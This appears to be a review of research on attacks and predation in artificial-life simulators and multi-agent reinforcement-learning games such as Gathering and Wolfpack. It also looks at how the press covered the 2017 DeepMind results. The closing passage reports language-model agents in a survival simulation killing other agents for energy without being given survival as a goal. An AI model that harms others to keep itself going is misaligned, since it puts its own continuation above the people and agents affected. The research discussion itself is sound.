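Avida, a simulator that Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, gives each program a private memory, so a program that lacks a routine cannot run a neighbour's copy. Parasites exist in Avida only if experimenters add them. According to *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* (2023), free-living programs in Avida cannot evolve into pathogens, nor pathogens into free-living programs. These experiments therefore can't show how exploitation begins, but with proper controls they can show how it affects a population over many generations.

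In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues tested whether parasites make their hosts more complex. A host had to perform at least one of nine logic functions on binary numbers to get the resources it needed to reproduce. The simplest functions need one NAND operation (a basic logical step), and the hardest, EQU, needs five. Harder functions brought no extra resources. Zaman and colleagues wrote the infection rule themselves. A parasite could infect a host if the two shared at least one function, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time.

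They ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without, all starting from a host that could perform only one of the simplest functions. EQU evolved in 17 of the populations with parasites and in none of the others. A host could escape infection by switching to a function that the parasites around it lacked. But the parasites accumulated four or five functions each, so a host lineage that returned to an old function met parasites that could still use it, and the functions that remained safe were mostly harder ones. Without this accumulation, hosts might have cycled endlessly between two easy functions.

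Further treatments supported this explanation. When Zaman and colleagues removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts ended up less complex than those that kept their parasites, but more complex than those that had never had any. In two other treatments, the parasites remained but could not evolve in response to the hosts. One fixed the mixture of parasites at the halfway point, and the other replayed the changes recorded in an earlier run. Hosts in both became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites could respond. When the researchers pitted single mutants against each other for 50 rounds, which eliminated the diversity of the parasite population, complexity no longer increased.

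Mutations that swapped one function for another were also more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in the controls. The range of hosts that the parasites could infect evolved, as did the hosts' ways of escaping them. The theft and its size did not evolve, because the rules fixed both.

### Predators and prey in Avida

In a separate line of work, researchers let Avida's programs move around a grid. In *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence*, Wagner, Zaman and colleagues (2013) added an instruction that lets an organism kill and eat another directly in front of it. The founding organisms lacked this instruction, so it could enter a genome only by mutation. As in Polyworld, the researchers supplied the attack but left its use to evolution.

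Each trial began with nine identical prey that moved at random and grazed. An organism needed ten units of food to reproduce. A successful attacker received 10% of what its victim had eaten, so a predator that killed only prey with ten units each needed ten kills to produce one offspring. It could not also graze, because the program classified any organism that made a successful attack as a predator, and only prey could graze. The first killers in each trial were also cannibals by the definition used here, since they and their victims came from the same founding prey and the program classified the killers as a separate kind only after they attacked.

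Wagner and colleagues ran 30 trials per treatment for about 19,500 prey generations. Prey that evolved with predators based 9.4% of their actions on sensory information, compared with 5.0% for prey that evolved without them. Adding barriers to the landscape had no detectable effect on this figure. The rate at which predators attacked the evolving prey fell by about a third over the experiment, and the prey became better at finding food. When the two kinds of prey competed in new worlds without predators, a typical population that had evolved with predators won 23.5 of its 30 contests, while a typical control population won 7.

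In these trials, attacks could not succeed while there were fewer than 700 prey, a minimum that Wagner and colleagues set to keep prey densities comparable. This limits what the trials can show about predation, because the rule protected any lineage of predators that would otherwise have eaten so many prey that it starved.

Later experiments also relied on an added attack instruction. *From Cues to Signals* (2014) used it to study how prey come to mimic other organisms. In *The Roles of Standing Genetic Variation and Evolutionary History* (2014), a further period of evolution made all prey populations harder to attack except those that started as clones and whose ancestors had never met a predator.

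### Replicators that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida both start with a hand-written program that copies itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without one, filling a soup with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. Only a small fraction of the bytes were valid instructions in a very simple programming language. At each step, the simulator joins two strings end to end, runs the result as a single program, and separates them again. The running program can write anywhere in the joined string, including over its own code. The simulator does not score strings, and it never adds or removes any.

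In experiments by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. The number of strings in the soup is fixed, so a program can copy itself only by overwriting its partner, whereas in Tierra the reaper clears space for offspring. The researchers call the overwritten string "food". Overwriting technically meets the definition of predation, since the copier disables its partner and gains the space.

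At first, however, the destruction is a by-product. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues show one of their replicators copying itself just as well onto a string of zeros, so it gains nothing from wrecking its partner's code. Once the soup is full of replicators, destruction helps, because a variant can spread only by overwriting others, and the rivals it erases can no longer overwrite it. When the researchers arranged programs on a grid, where each could reach only its near neighbours, different replicators competed for territory.

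The result does not hold for every language. In SUBLEQ, no replicator arose from random strings. The shortest one the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, and it often took over a soup when they planted it there.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other, and less because of random mutation. In July 2026, Knierim, Versari and colleagues, a team that included two of the same researchers, revised this conclusion. Working in *BFF*, they used a new test that detects a replicator as soon as it appears, whereas the earlier work had to wait until one took over. Interacting programs produced their first replicator after about 5 million tested programs on average, compared with about 29 million for strings drawn uniformly at random. But the average for random draws fell to about 94,000 when they drew valid instructions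 half the time and included a byte value that makes it easier to copy onto the partner string.

A replicator therefore cannot take over without interaction, although interaction is not an especially good way to find one. A program that cannot write on its neighbours stays a single copy, however good it is at replicating. Write permission plays the same role in this soup as permission to run other programs' code does in Tierra.

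### Core War programs evolved by a language model

Core War, a programming game from 1984, is an ancestor of these simulators. Players write programs called warriors, which share a circular memory of typically 8,000 cells with no write protection. A warrior wins by being the last one running, for example by placing a halting instruction where an opponent will execute it. Fortuna and colleagues trace Ray's Tierra back to Core War through Steen Rasmussen's version, which added mutation a year before Tierra appeared.

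Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, returned to the game and replaced random mutation with a language model. The model receives an existing warrior, a manual for the warriors' language, and instructions to change the warrior in ways that might improve its performance. The simulator then runs the battles. In each round, the goal is to find a new warrior that defeats all the winners of earlier rounds.

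Attacking is the stated objective here, since the game rewards making opponents crash and the search keeps the warriors that do it best. The language model edits the programs between battles but doesn't fight in them, so the warriors' aggression isn't evidence of how a language model would behave as an agent in a shared world.

Kumar and colleagues did not specify how the warriors would win. They tested the evolved warriors against 294 written by people. Warriors evolved against a single opponent could, as a group, defeat or match 283 of these, but any one of them beat only about 28%. Over more rounds, as the list of past winners grew, individual warriors became more general. Warriors from independent runs also came to behave more alike, which Kumar and colleagues compare to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

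Selection may not be the only reason for that convergence. In every run, a language model writes the changes, and its training covered programming and perhaps four decades of published warriors. Some of the similarity could therefore come from the model's tendencies accumulating with each edit. A run with purely random mutation would help separate the two causes. Kumar and colleagues note that their algorithm can work this way, but most random changes to a warrior break it, so the search would take far longer.

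## Predation without a reward in populations of 60,000 agents

Yaeger's large Polyworld runs had a few hundred agents. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 60,000 at a time on a map of about a million cells, at roughly 40 steps per second. They ran each main experiment four times in worlds of several sizes, and recorded how often agents attacked and how many they killed. Their simulation has no reward or fitness function, not even the temporary one Yaeger used to get a population started.

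### What an agent needs and how it can kill

An agent's network stays the same for life. A child gets a copy of its parent's network with a little random noise added to the weights. John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, quotes Aaron Walsman, who led the project, as saying that "the only way an agent changes is through mutation." The networks have roughly 22,500 weights and no memory. Each action depends on what the agent senses at that moment and on a random draw, so an agent cannot remember a rival or carry a plan from one step to the next.

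Agents need water, energy and biomass. Every action uses some water, which returns to the landscape, and some energy, which is lost. New energy grows slowly on biomass that lies in the open. Bodies are made of biomass, and the total amount of it never changes. To reproduce, an agent must first collect enough spare biomass to build a child. In the largest world, agents that could see held about 37% of all biomass in their bodies, where no other agent could get at it until they died.

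An attack removes 10 health points, the most an agent can have, so it kills every agent in the three-by-three block of cells directly in front of the attacker. Each victim's resources fall onto the cell where it stood. The killer must then walk there and eat the water, energy and biomass with separate actions, and a neighbour may get there first. Bejjani and colleagues report kills but not how often killers ate what their victims left, so their figures are a better measure of attacks than of predation.

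The designers decided that agents could attack, how deadly an attack was and what the attacker gained, but left evolution to determine when agents would attack. Not every simulation of this kind lets agents attack. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023), agents can only move or stay still, and *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes no attack among its agents' actions. Neither study reports any attacks, but this is not evidence that their agents were peaceful.

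### Eating the dead without killing

These rules make bodies valuable even when agents can't attack. In one set of experiments, Bejjani and colleagues disabled attacks and put the agents in a world with a beach. Agents that strayed onto land often couldn't find their way back to the water and died, leaving their biomass on land. In one run where agents had no sense of direction, this nearly doubled the biomass on land within 50,000 steps. The water then held too little biomass to support the population, and the last agent died around step 185,000.

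When agents had a compass, some lineages evolved to walk inland, eat and return, which Bejjani and colleagues call mining. Mining appeared in 17 of 20 runs with a compass and in one of 20 without. Much of the biomass on land came from dead agents, so the miners were cannibals, although they could not attack other agents.

Mining also evolved more reliably in large worlds. To test whether a large world behaves just like the average of many small ones, Bejjani and colleagues compared 4 large worlds with 64 small ones that had the same combined area and number of starting agents. Mining evolved in all the large worlds, while many of the small populations died out, so size itself made a difference for mining. The researchers did not repeat this comparison for attacks.

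### Sighted and blind agents

The experiment on attacks compared two kinds of agent in a terrain called Ocean. Both kinds could attack and could sense their own condition, the resources in their cell, and the direction they faced. The sighted kind could also see a seven-by-seven patch of cells around itself. Each kind evolved in worlds of four sizes, with four runs per size lasting up to 2 million steps.

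In the 512-by-512 world, sighted agents attacked in 1.5% of their steps and killed 0.75 agents per attack. Blind agents attacked three times as often but killed only half as many agents per attack. The difference was larger still in the biggest world. (A kill rate of 0.75 does not mean that three attacks in four succeeded. One attack can kill several agents, so the share that hit anyone may be lower.)

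| World | Agents | Average population | Steps spent attacking | Kills per attack | Expected from random strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | Sighted | 63,198 | 1.5% | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| | Blind | 22,788 | 6.5% | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 512 × 512 | Sighted | 16,345 | 1.5% | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| | Blind | 7,323 | 4.5% | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 256 × 256 | Sighted | 4,213 | 1.4% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| | Blind | 2,473 | 2.1% | 0.69 | 0.34 |
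| 128 × 128 | Sighted | 1,092 | 1.1% | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| | Blind | 848 | 14.8% | 0.85 | 0.47 |

The 14.8% in the bottom row comes almost entirely from one population that died out. Its few remaining agents attacked so often that its average rose to 56%. The other three populations averaged about 1.1%.

Bejjani and colleagues suggest that fewer but more accurate attacks indicate specialised predation. Attacking an empty cell uses a step, some energy and some water, and gains the agent nothing. A blind agent cannot directly detect whether another agent is in front of it. In a sighted agent, mutation can strengthen the connection between seeing a neighbour and attacking. A lineage with that connection would waste fewer attacks, so it would attack less often but more accurately, as the sighted agents did.

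A further experiment, which varied the agents' range of vision, fits this explanation. Agents that saw only a three-by-three patch around themselves behaved much like blind ones, while a nine-by-nine patch brought little improvement over seven-by-seven. An attack reaches three cells ahead, which is exactly as far as agents can see with the seven-by-seven patch. With the three-by-three patch, they see only one cell ahead. Better foraging could also explain these results, because agents use sight to find food.

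The kill rates have another problem, which is that the sighted populations were much denser. In a crowd, even a badly aimed attack is likely to hit someone. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of this effect, not a result from the study. If $N$ agents stood evenly spaced on a map of $C$ cells, an attack on nine cells at random would hit on average

$$\frac{9N}{C}$$

agents. For the largest world, this gives 0.54 for the sighted population and 0.20 for the blind one. The sighted agents killed about 1.35 times as many as this estimate and the blind agents about 1.2 times as many, so most of the difference between 0.73 and 0.24 could come from crowding.

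The agents are not evenly spaced, as the comparison with random attacks assumes, so the comparison doesn't rule out skilled aim. If sighted agents keep away from each other, a random attack would hit fewer than 0.54 agents on average, and their aim is better than the comparison suggests. If they gather around food, a random attack would hit more, and their aim is worse than it suggests.

Another possible explanation for the low number of attacks is that an agent can take only one action per step, so an agent that sees food all around it gives up a likely meal by attacking. In the largest world, sighted agents spent 50% of their steps eating, compared with 39% for blind agents. Sighted agents were more accurate when they attacked, but they killed less often overall. Multiplying the attack rate by the success rate gives about 1.1 kills per step for every 100 sighted agents in that world, and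 about 1.6 for every 100 blind agents.

A more informative test would be to put an evolved agent in a small world, with and without a neighbour in front of it, and count its attacks. In *DIRT*, Wang, Van Amburg and colleagues describe tools for running such trials in their simulator. Hamon and colleagues ran similar trials on foraging, testing 50 evolved agents alone in small worlds, and found nine that ate less greedily when food was plentiful. Bejjani and colleagues report no such trial for attacks.

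### Crowds that look like hunting

Blind agents sometimes had high kill rates too, and Bejjani and colleagues warn that confounding factors make the cause hard to determine. Watching the runs, they saw that high rates sometimes occurred when agents clustered in one place. Sighted agents almost never formed such clusters and may have evolved to avoid each other.

Attacks can kill many agents in a cluster even when no agent is hunting. Blind agents tended to gather in the corners of the map, as agents that steered badly did in Polyworld. If a third of the cells in a crowded corner are occupied, an attack on any nine cells there kills three agents on average.

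A low attack rate and a high kill rate are not enough to show that agents hunt by sight, because some blind populations had both. One in the 256-by-256 world attacked in only 0.5% of steps and killed 1.07 agents per attack. Two blind populations in the smallest world attacked in 1% of steps or fewer and killed about one agent per attack. All three attacked less often than the sighted agents and killed more agents per attack. They may have relied on other cues, such as facing a particular direction while stuck in a corner.

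Bejjani and colleagues write that blind agents sometimes had high kill rates "in large grids", but the average rates they report rise from 0.24 to 0.85 as the grids get smaller. They may be referring to short peaks, which disappear in an average over 2 million steps.

### Weaker attacks and weaker newborns

If attacking spread because it benefited attackers, it should become less common when it benefits them less. Bejjani and colleagues tested this with sighted agents in the 256-by-256 world by reducing the damage of an attack from 10 health points to 5, and in other runs to 2.5. At 5 points, agents killed far fewer victims per attack and attacked much less often. The population grew, and its members moved and ate more. Reducing the damage to 2.5 made little further difference.

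The change in damage directly explains the drop in kills per attack but not the drop in attacks, especially since a larger population offered more targets. Bejjani and colleagues attribute the drop in attacks to selection, since a less lethal attack is less useful and so less likely to spread. The drop in attacks is better evidence that attacking was a means to an end than the comparison between sighted and blind agents is. Polyworld's creatures could fight while doing something else, so their victims' injuries might have been a by-product. In this simulation, an attack takes the whole step, so a lineage that keeps attacking without benefit loses time that its competitors spend eating.

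The benefit to the killer is less clear. A killer can eat its victim's resources, which Bejjani and colleagues call a basic form of predation. It can also remove a competitor for nearby food, and John describes fighting as a way to win contested resources. Yaeger's experiment without carcasses suggests a way to tell which benefit matters more. The simulator could scatter each victim's resources across the map, keeping total biomass constant without feeding the killer. If agents still attacked as often, the main benefit would be the removal of competitors. None of the study's ablations changes where a dead agent's resources go.

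In another ablation, Bejjani and colleagues lowered newborns' starting health from 5 points to 1 and halved the rate at which agents heal. Agents then attacked less often and moved slightly more, perhaps because weak newborns have to concentrate on foraging until they have grown. Kills per attack did not change significantly, which is unsurprising because a full-strength attack kills an agent however healthy it is.

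### Newborns and relatives

The simulator places each child in the cell directly behind its parent, and agents attack forwards. A parent would have to turn twice to attack its newborn, and by then the child might have moved. This probably limits how often parents kill their newborns, but that is an inference from the geometry, which Bejjani and colleagues did not test.

The same rule may have made attacking easier to evolve. Because children appear behind their parents, an agent can attack straight after reproducing without destroying its own offspring. If children appeared in front, these attacks would destroy them, and selection would work against frequent attackers. Comparing runs that place newborns in front with runs that place them behind would show whether placement makes a difference.

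Parents also have little to gain from eating their young. A child's biomass and starting resources come from its only parent, so a parent that ate its newborn would at best get back what it had just given. Unlike early versions of Polyworld, the simulation gives newborns no free energy, and there is no second parent whose contribution the first could gain by eating the child.

Neither rule protects a newborn from anyone else. A stranger or older sibling that kills it can take everything the parent provided. Because children are born next to their parents, many of an agent's neighbours are likely to be relatives, especially in a packed corner. The experiment with weaker attacks hints that newborns were not the main victims. An attack of 5 points still kills a newborn that hasn't healed, so agents that lived mainly on newborns would have lost little when the damage was halved. But newborns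 with enough energy can heal quickly, so this evidence is weak.

Bejjani and colleagues did not measure attacks on kin, so nobody knows how often their agents killed relatives. The simulator can record a family tree of every agent that ever lived, so this could be measured. The measurement would have to compare the victims with the other agents within reach, because an agent surrounded by relatives will kill many of them even if it attacks at random. Sighted agents might be able to recognise kin by colour, which is visible and inherited with small mutations, but Bejjani and colleagues do not report whether any lineage evolved to spare agents of its own colour.

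## Reward-trained agents that disable rivals in Gathering and Wolfpack

In the simulation by Bejjani and colleagues, a killer could benefit from a death by eating what the victim left or by having one fewer competitor. Only the second benefit exists in Gathering, a game that Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). Two agents collect apples, and each can fire a beam that knocks the other out of the game for a while. The victim leaves nothing to eat, so the attack removes a competitor but is not predation. The researchers trained agents in worlds with more or fewer apples and measured how often they fired.

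### The game and the training

In Gathering, an agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects. The apple then disappears and grows back after a fixed number of steps. Besides moving, turning and standing still, an agent can fire a beam straight ahead. A rival that takes two hits leaves the game for a fixed number of steps and then returns. Neither agent gains or loses points from a hit, and firing uses up a step but has no other penalty.

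Each agent sees a picture of the squares around it, up to 15 ahead and 10 to either side, with itself in blue and its rival in red. A neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units uses this picture to estimate the value of each of the eight actions. Training uses the same Q-learning rule as the million-agent study. The agents start by acting at random, and the share of random actions gradually falls to one in ten. Each agent learns only from its own points and treats its rival as part of the environment. In an e-mail quoted by TechCentral's *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us*, Leibo said that the agents had no short-term memory and so could not infer what the other intended. This also meant that an agent could not remember that its rival had just shot at it.

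Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long victims stayed out, and trained agents for 40 million steps under each combination. They measured "aggressiveness" by the beam-use rate, the number of shots divided by the time both agents were in play. The rate was higher where apples were scarcer or victims stayed out longer. These differences appeared early in training, and any later changes in the rate were almost always increases.

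The beam-use rate counts misses as well as hits. When apples are scarce, an agent often has none within reach and loses almost nothing by firing, so some of the extra firing could be idle. The effect of the victim's time out suggests that idle firing isn't the whole explanation, because how long a rival stays out makes no difference to a shot aimed at nobody. But if the count includes shots fired while the rival was out, longer absences would raise the rate automatically by shortening the time the count is divided by. Counting only shots fired with the rival in the line of fire would have avoided both problems.

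### When an attack pays

Suppose an agent collects $s$ apples per step when it is alone and $h$ when it shares the field. It needs $c$ steps to aim and land its hits, during which it collects nothing, and its rival then stays away for $T$ steps. Over the whole period an attacker collects $Ts$ apples, while an agent that ignores its rival collects $(c+T)h$. Attacking therefore pays when

$$T(s-h) > c\,h$$

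The left side is the attacker's extra harvest while the rival is away, and the right side is the harvest the attacker gives up while aiming. Two invented cases show how much the comparison depends on the apple supply.

| | Scarce apples | Abundant apples |
|---|---|---|
| Apples per step alone, $s$ | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Apples per step when sharing, $h$ | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Steps the rival stays out, $T$ | 25 | 25 |
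| Steps spent aiming, $c$ | 5 | 5 |
| Gain, $T(s-h)$ | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Cost, $c\,h$ | 0.25 | 1.45 |
| An attack pays if the rival stays out for more than | 5 steps | 145 steps |

In the scarce world, one agent alone collects as much as two together, so whatever the attacker gains, its rival loses. In the abundant world, the rival barely reduces the attacker's harvest, and removing it cuts the pair's total from 0.58 apples per step to 0.30. The formula assumes an unarmed rival. If the rival can fire back, hitting it also makes the attacker somewhat safer, so attacking becomes worthwhile a little sooner.

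An agent that attacks collects fewer apples now and more later, so attacking is less worthwhile if the agent heavily discounts future rewards. In the scarce case, attacking increases the agent's total discounted reward at the paper's default discount factor of 0.99 per step, but not below about 0.87. Leibo and colleagues also found that trained agents with a higher discount factor fired more, except where apples grew back faster than a single agent could pick them. In those worlds, no agent learned to attack, whatever its discount factor.

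The reward has no term for the rival, and competition for apples is enough to explain why beam use varied as it did. To check for other causes, a researcher could train new agents beside a rival that can neither pick apples nor shoot. They would gain nothing by hitting it, so any aimed fire that remained would need another explanation.

### Cooperation and defection as whole policies

Yaeger compared the fighting in Polyworld to the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known *social dilemma*. In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does, yet each player has a reason not to cooperate. In the version Leibo and colleagues give, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A player might defect out of greed, to get 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, or out of fear, to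 get 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A game needs only one of these temptations to count as a social dilemma, provided that mutual cooperation also beats taking turns at exploiting each other.

Cooperating in Gathering takes a series of actions rather than the single choice of the prisoner's dilemma, so Leibo and colleagues apply "cooperate" and "defect" to *policies*, the rules by which an agent chooses actions from what it sees. They counted agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals from play as cooperators, and agents trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. They then paired the agents for whole games and entered the average scores in a two-by-two table. If the table meets the conditions for a social dilemma, the game is a *sequential social dilemma*. Most of the Gathering settings that qualified were prisoner's dilemmas. Two defectors knock each other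 out in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while an agent that never fires at a defector gets no such time.

"Cooperation" overstates what the peaceful agents do. They collect apples without firing the beam, and they may not take the other agent into account at all.

### Wolfpack and the effect of network size

In Wolfpack, two agents, the wolves, chase a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are in range. Leibo and colleagues explain that two wolves can better protect the carcass from scavengers, but this is only a narrative added to the reward values. Predation is therefore part of the design, and the paper counts a lone capture as defection. A lone capture leaves the partner without a share but does it no other harm, so it is not an attack.

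Joint captures became more common as the bonus and the radius grew. Some pairs learned to find each other first and hunt together. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited beside it for its partner. Leibo and colleagues also varied three properties of the learning agents in both games.

| Change to the agents | Shots in Gathering | Lone captures in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More | More |
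| Larger store of past experience to learn from | Fewer | Fewer |
| Larger network | More | Fewer |

The larger store held a million steps instead of 100,000. Leibo and colleagues think the extra experience of the rival helps an agent more with dodging than with aiming.

They explain the effect of network size by arguing that larger networks learn the harder behaviour in each game better. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while ignoring its rival, but to attack it has to line up a shot at a moving target. In Wolfpack, arriving together is harder than hunting alone. Larger networks therefore lead to more attacks in Gathering and more teamwork in Wolfpack. An agent that aims badly has a large $c$ in the formula. In the scarce case above, attacking no longer increases an agent's total reward once aiming takes 25 steps or more.

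The explanation fits both games, but it came after the results. Giving the agents in Gathering a beam that never misses could test it. If larger networks attack more only because they aim better, the difference in attack rates between large and small networks should then shrink or disappear.

### What the press added in 2017

Several headlines called the agents "highly aggressive". The phrase comes from the paper, where it describes policies that use the beam often, but most reports left out that definition.

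In the Gathering experiment, different agents learned in different worlds, each with a fixed regrowth time for apples. Some news reports instead described a single pair of agents changing over time. According to Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* (2017), the pair was peaceful at the start and became more aggressive as the pile of fruit dwindled. DeepMind's own summary may have encouraged the mistake. In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) write that agents learn to tag each other "as the number of apples is reduced". The research paper reports 40 million steps, or 40,000 games of 1,000 steps each, which Quartz's *Google’s AI got “highly aggressive” when competition got stressful* reported as 40 million rounds.

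Other reports attributed feelings to the agents. Quartz's headline described the competition as getting "stressful". ScienceAlert mentioned Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, and wrote that DeepMind turns aggressive when it "feels like it's about to lose". The network's only input is the picture of its surroundings, which doesn't include the score, so it can't detect that it is losing. HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* claimed to offer insight into the "psychology" of selfish machines. The researchers' own vocabulary made such descriptions easier. The paper uses "greed" and "fear" to mean differences between payoffs, and HuffPost UK quoted Leibo as saying that some aspects of human-like behaviour emerge from environment and learning.

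ScienceAlert turned the effect of network size into a claim about intelligence, writing that "less intelligent" versions left their beams unused and that aggression set in only with more complex ones. But the small networks fired too, and DeepMind's summary shows that they also fired more as scarcity increased. ScienceAlert described the cooperation in Wolfpack but didn't mention that larger networks cooperated more there, the result that counts most against a link between intelligence and aggression. The academic blog post *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2017) reported both effects of network size backwards, but its main complaint, that everything depends on the game, is a fair reading of the paper.

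The headline of Bloomberg News' *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate* (2017) refers to killing, though a tagged agent returns after a set time. In *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate*, Morris (2017) concluded that smart robots have no inherent hesitation to harm one another, or presumably any human in their way. The claim about harming one another is true of these agents in a limited sense, because nothing in their reward discouraged firing. The experiment doesn't support the claim about humans, since it didn't include people or anything representing them. Morris also pointed out that designers could build in rules that override an agent's narrow aims.

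The designers supplied the agents' lasers, but they supplied the same weapon in every world, and agents with the same reward used it much more in some worlds than in others. This variation counts against the argument of Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, that the result tells us "nothing at all" because an AI that plays a game with lasers will naturally fire them. Loukides comes close to granting the point when he writes that the computer would shoot only as part of an efficient strategy, not because it is scared or because shooting is fun. Payne (2017), in *Opening salvo fired in coming war with machines*, similarly thought the agents fought for individual gain, whereas human cooperation and conflict grew out of a long history of war between groups.

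### Changing the reward

Loukides's remedy was to leave out the gun. Most later researchers have kept it and changed what the agents learn to maximise.

The simplest change is to penalize shots. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) describes a version of Cleanup, a related game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. In this version, an agent loses 1 point each time it fires at a rival. With the same penalty in Gathering, where an attack takes two hits, the attacker's loss in the scarce case would rise from 0.25 to 2.25, well above the gain of 1.25. The penalty doesn't make an agent care about its rival, and a large enough reward would still make attacking worthwhile.

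Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, instead gave agents a distaste for unequal outcomes. With $N$ agents, each learns to maximise

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j - e_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i - e_j,\,0)$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own reward and $e_i$ a running total of its rewards in which older ones count for less. The weight $\alpha$ sets the penalty for being behind others, and $\beta$ the penalty for being ahead. Suppose two agents have running totals of 6 and 2, and both weights are 0.5. Each then loses 2 points per step. If the leader knocks out the other agent, the gap widens and its penalty grows. If the agent that is behind knocks out the leader, the leader's total shrinks and the penalty falls.

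Inequity aversion can therefore discourage one attack and encourage another. Hughes and colleagues describe people with such preferences as pro-social and ready to punish defectors, and they apply this idea to learning agents. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) explain that aversion to being ahead leads agents to share the cleaning in Cleanup, while aversion to being behind gives them a reason to fire at agents that take too much in Commons Harvest. In that game, apples regrow only if the players leave some uneaten. An observer who counted only shots could mistake this enforcement for the competition seen in Gathering.

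The formula requires each agent to know the others' rewards, which are seldom visible outside a simulation. Mohamed and colleagues had each agent learn to predict its own reward, then use what it had learned to estimate the others' rewards from what it saw them do. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents using these estimates collected more than agents that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In Commons Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards collected the most, but nearly all of the extra went to a single agent. The estimates were least accurate in that game, partly because the beam's large penalties dominated them.

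*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports that in two-player Cleanup, agents that combined altruism with fairness collected significantly more than selfish or inequity-averse agents, and that the inequity-averse agents' results fluctuated considerably. Both 2026 studies are better evidence about how much a group harvests and how it divides the harvest than about how often its members attack.

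*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) studies how reputation acts on a different temptation, free-riding. In its game, Cleanup, an agent does best by picking apples while everyone else cleans. The study finds this incentive among human players, as Hughes and colleagues had among learning agents. Concern for reputation might persuade a player to do its share of the cleaning, but it could do little in the original Gathering, where the agents had no memory and so could not keep track of a rival's behavior.

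### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Agents that have learned to leave each other alone may not do the same with agents they did not train with. Melting Pot, a collection of test games, tests for this by placing trained agents among unfamiliar ones. According to *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025), these partners have pre-trained policies, and a hit in the Cleanup game removes a player for 50 steps.

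A high score in Melting Pot doesn't necessarily indicate peaceful behaviour. In the contest that *Beyond the high score* (2025) analyses, an entry's score is the average reward of the entered agents, rescaled so that anything above 1 beats the best baseline and anything below 0 is worse than the worst. The other players' rewards don't count, so agents that gained by shooting them would score well. Attacks can also protect a shared resource. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a version of Commons Harvest in which apples grow in closed rooms. Taking the last apple stops regrowth, but an agent has an incentive to take it before somebody else does. Two agents that guard a room together can safely leave some apples, and if they guard it with the beam, their shots help keep the apples growing.

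### Gathering with programs written by language models

Gallego revisited Gathering with ten agents that did not learn. A language model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a program that controlled all ten, then revised it three times based on the results. In one condition, the model received only the average reward. In the other, it also received measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, with a definition of each. Both conditions instructed the model to maximise the reward per agent.

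In Gallego's printed samples, the program written from the reward alone divided the field into strips but also had rules for shooting, chasing wounded opponents and fleeing. The program written with the extra measures assigned each apple to the nearest agent and never fired. The two conditions produced almost the same harvest. Gemini's programs averaged 4.58 apples per step with reward alone and 4.59 with the extra measures, and Claude's averaged 3.47 and 3.53. About 120 apple sites that regrow every 25 steps can supply at most 4.8 apples per step, so Gemini's programs had little room to improve in either condition.

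The combat rules are odd because the original incentive to attack was absent. All ten agents ran the same program, and the model's task was to raise their average reward, so an apple that one agent gained by shooting another did not raise the average. The rules may be imitation, since the prompt, like a shooting game's manual, called the other agents "rivals", explained how to knock them out and included a ready-made function for finding targets. The peaceful programs may also partly result from the wording, since the definition of peace stated that a higher value meant less aggression. Gallego could separate these influences by giving the beam and the rivals neutral names, and by giving the model the same measures without the one for peace.

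## Language-model agents that attack in survival simulations

In Gallego's study, the language models only wrote the programs that fought. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, had language models choose the agents' every move in a world where energy runs out. Some agents killed others for their energy, although nobody had given them survival as a goal.

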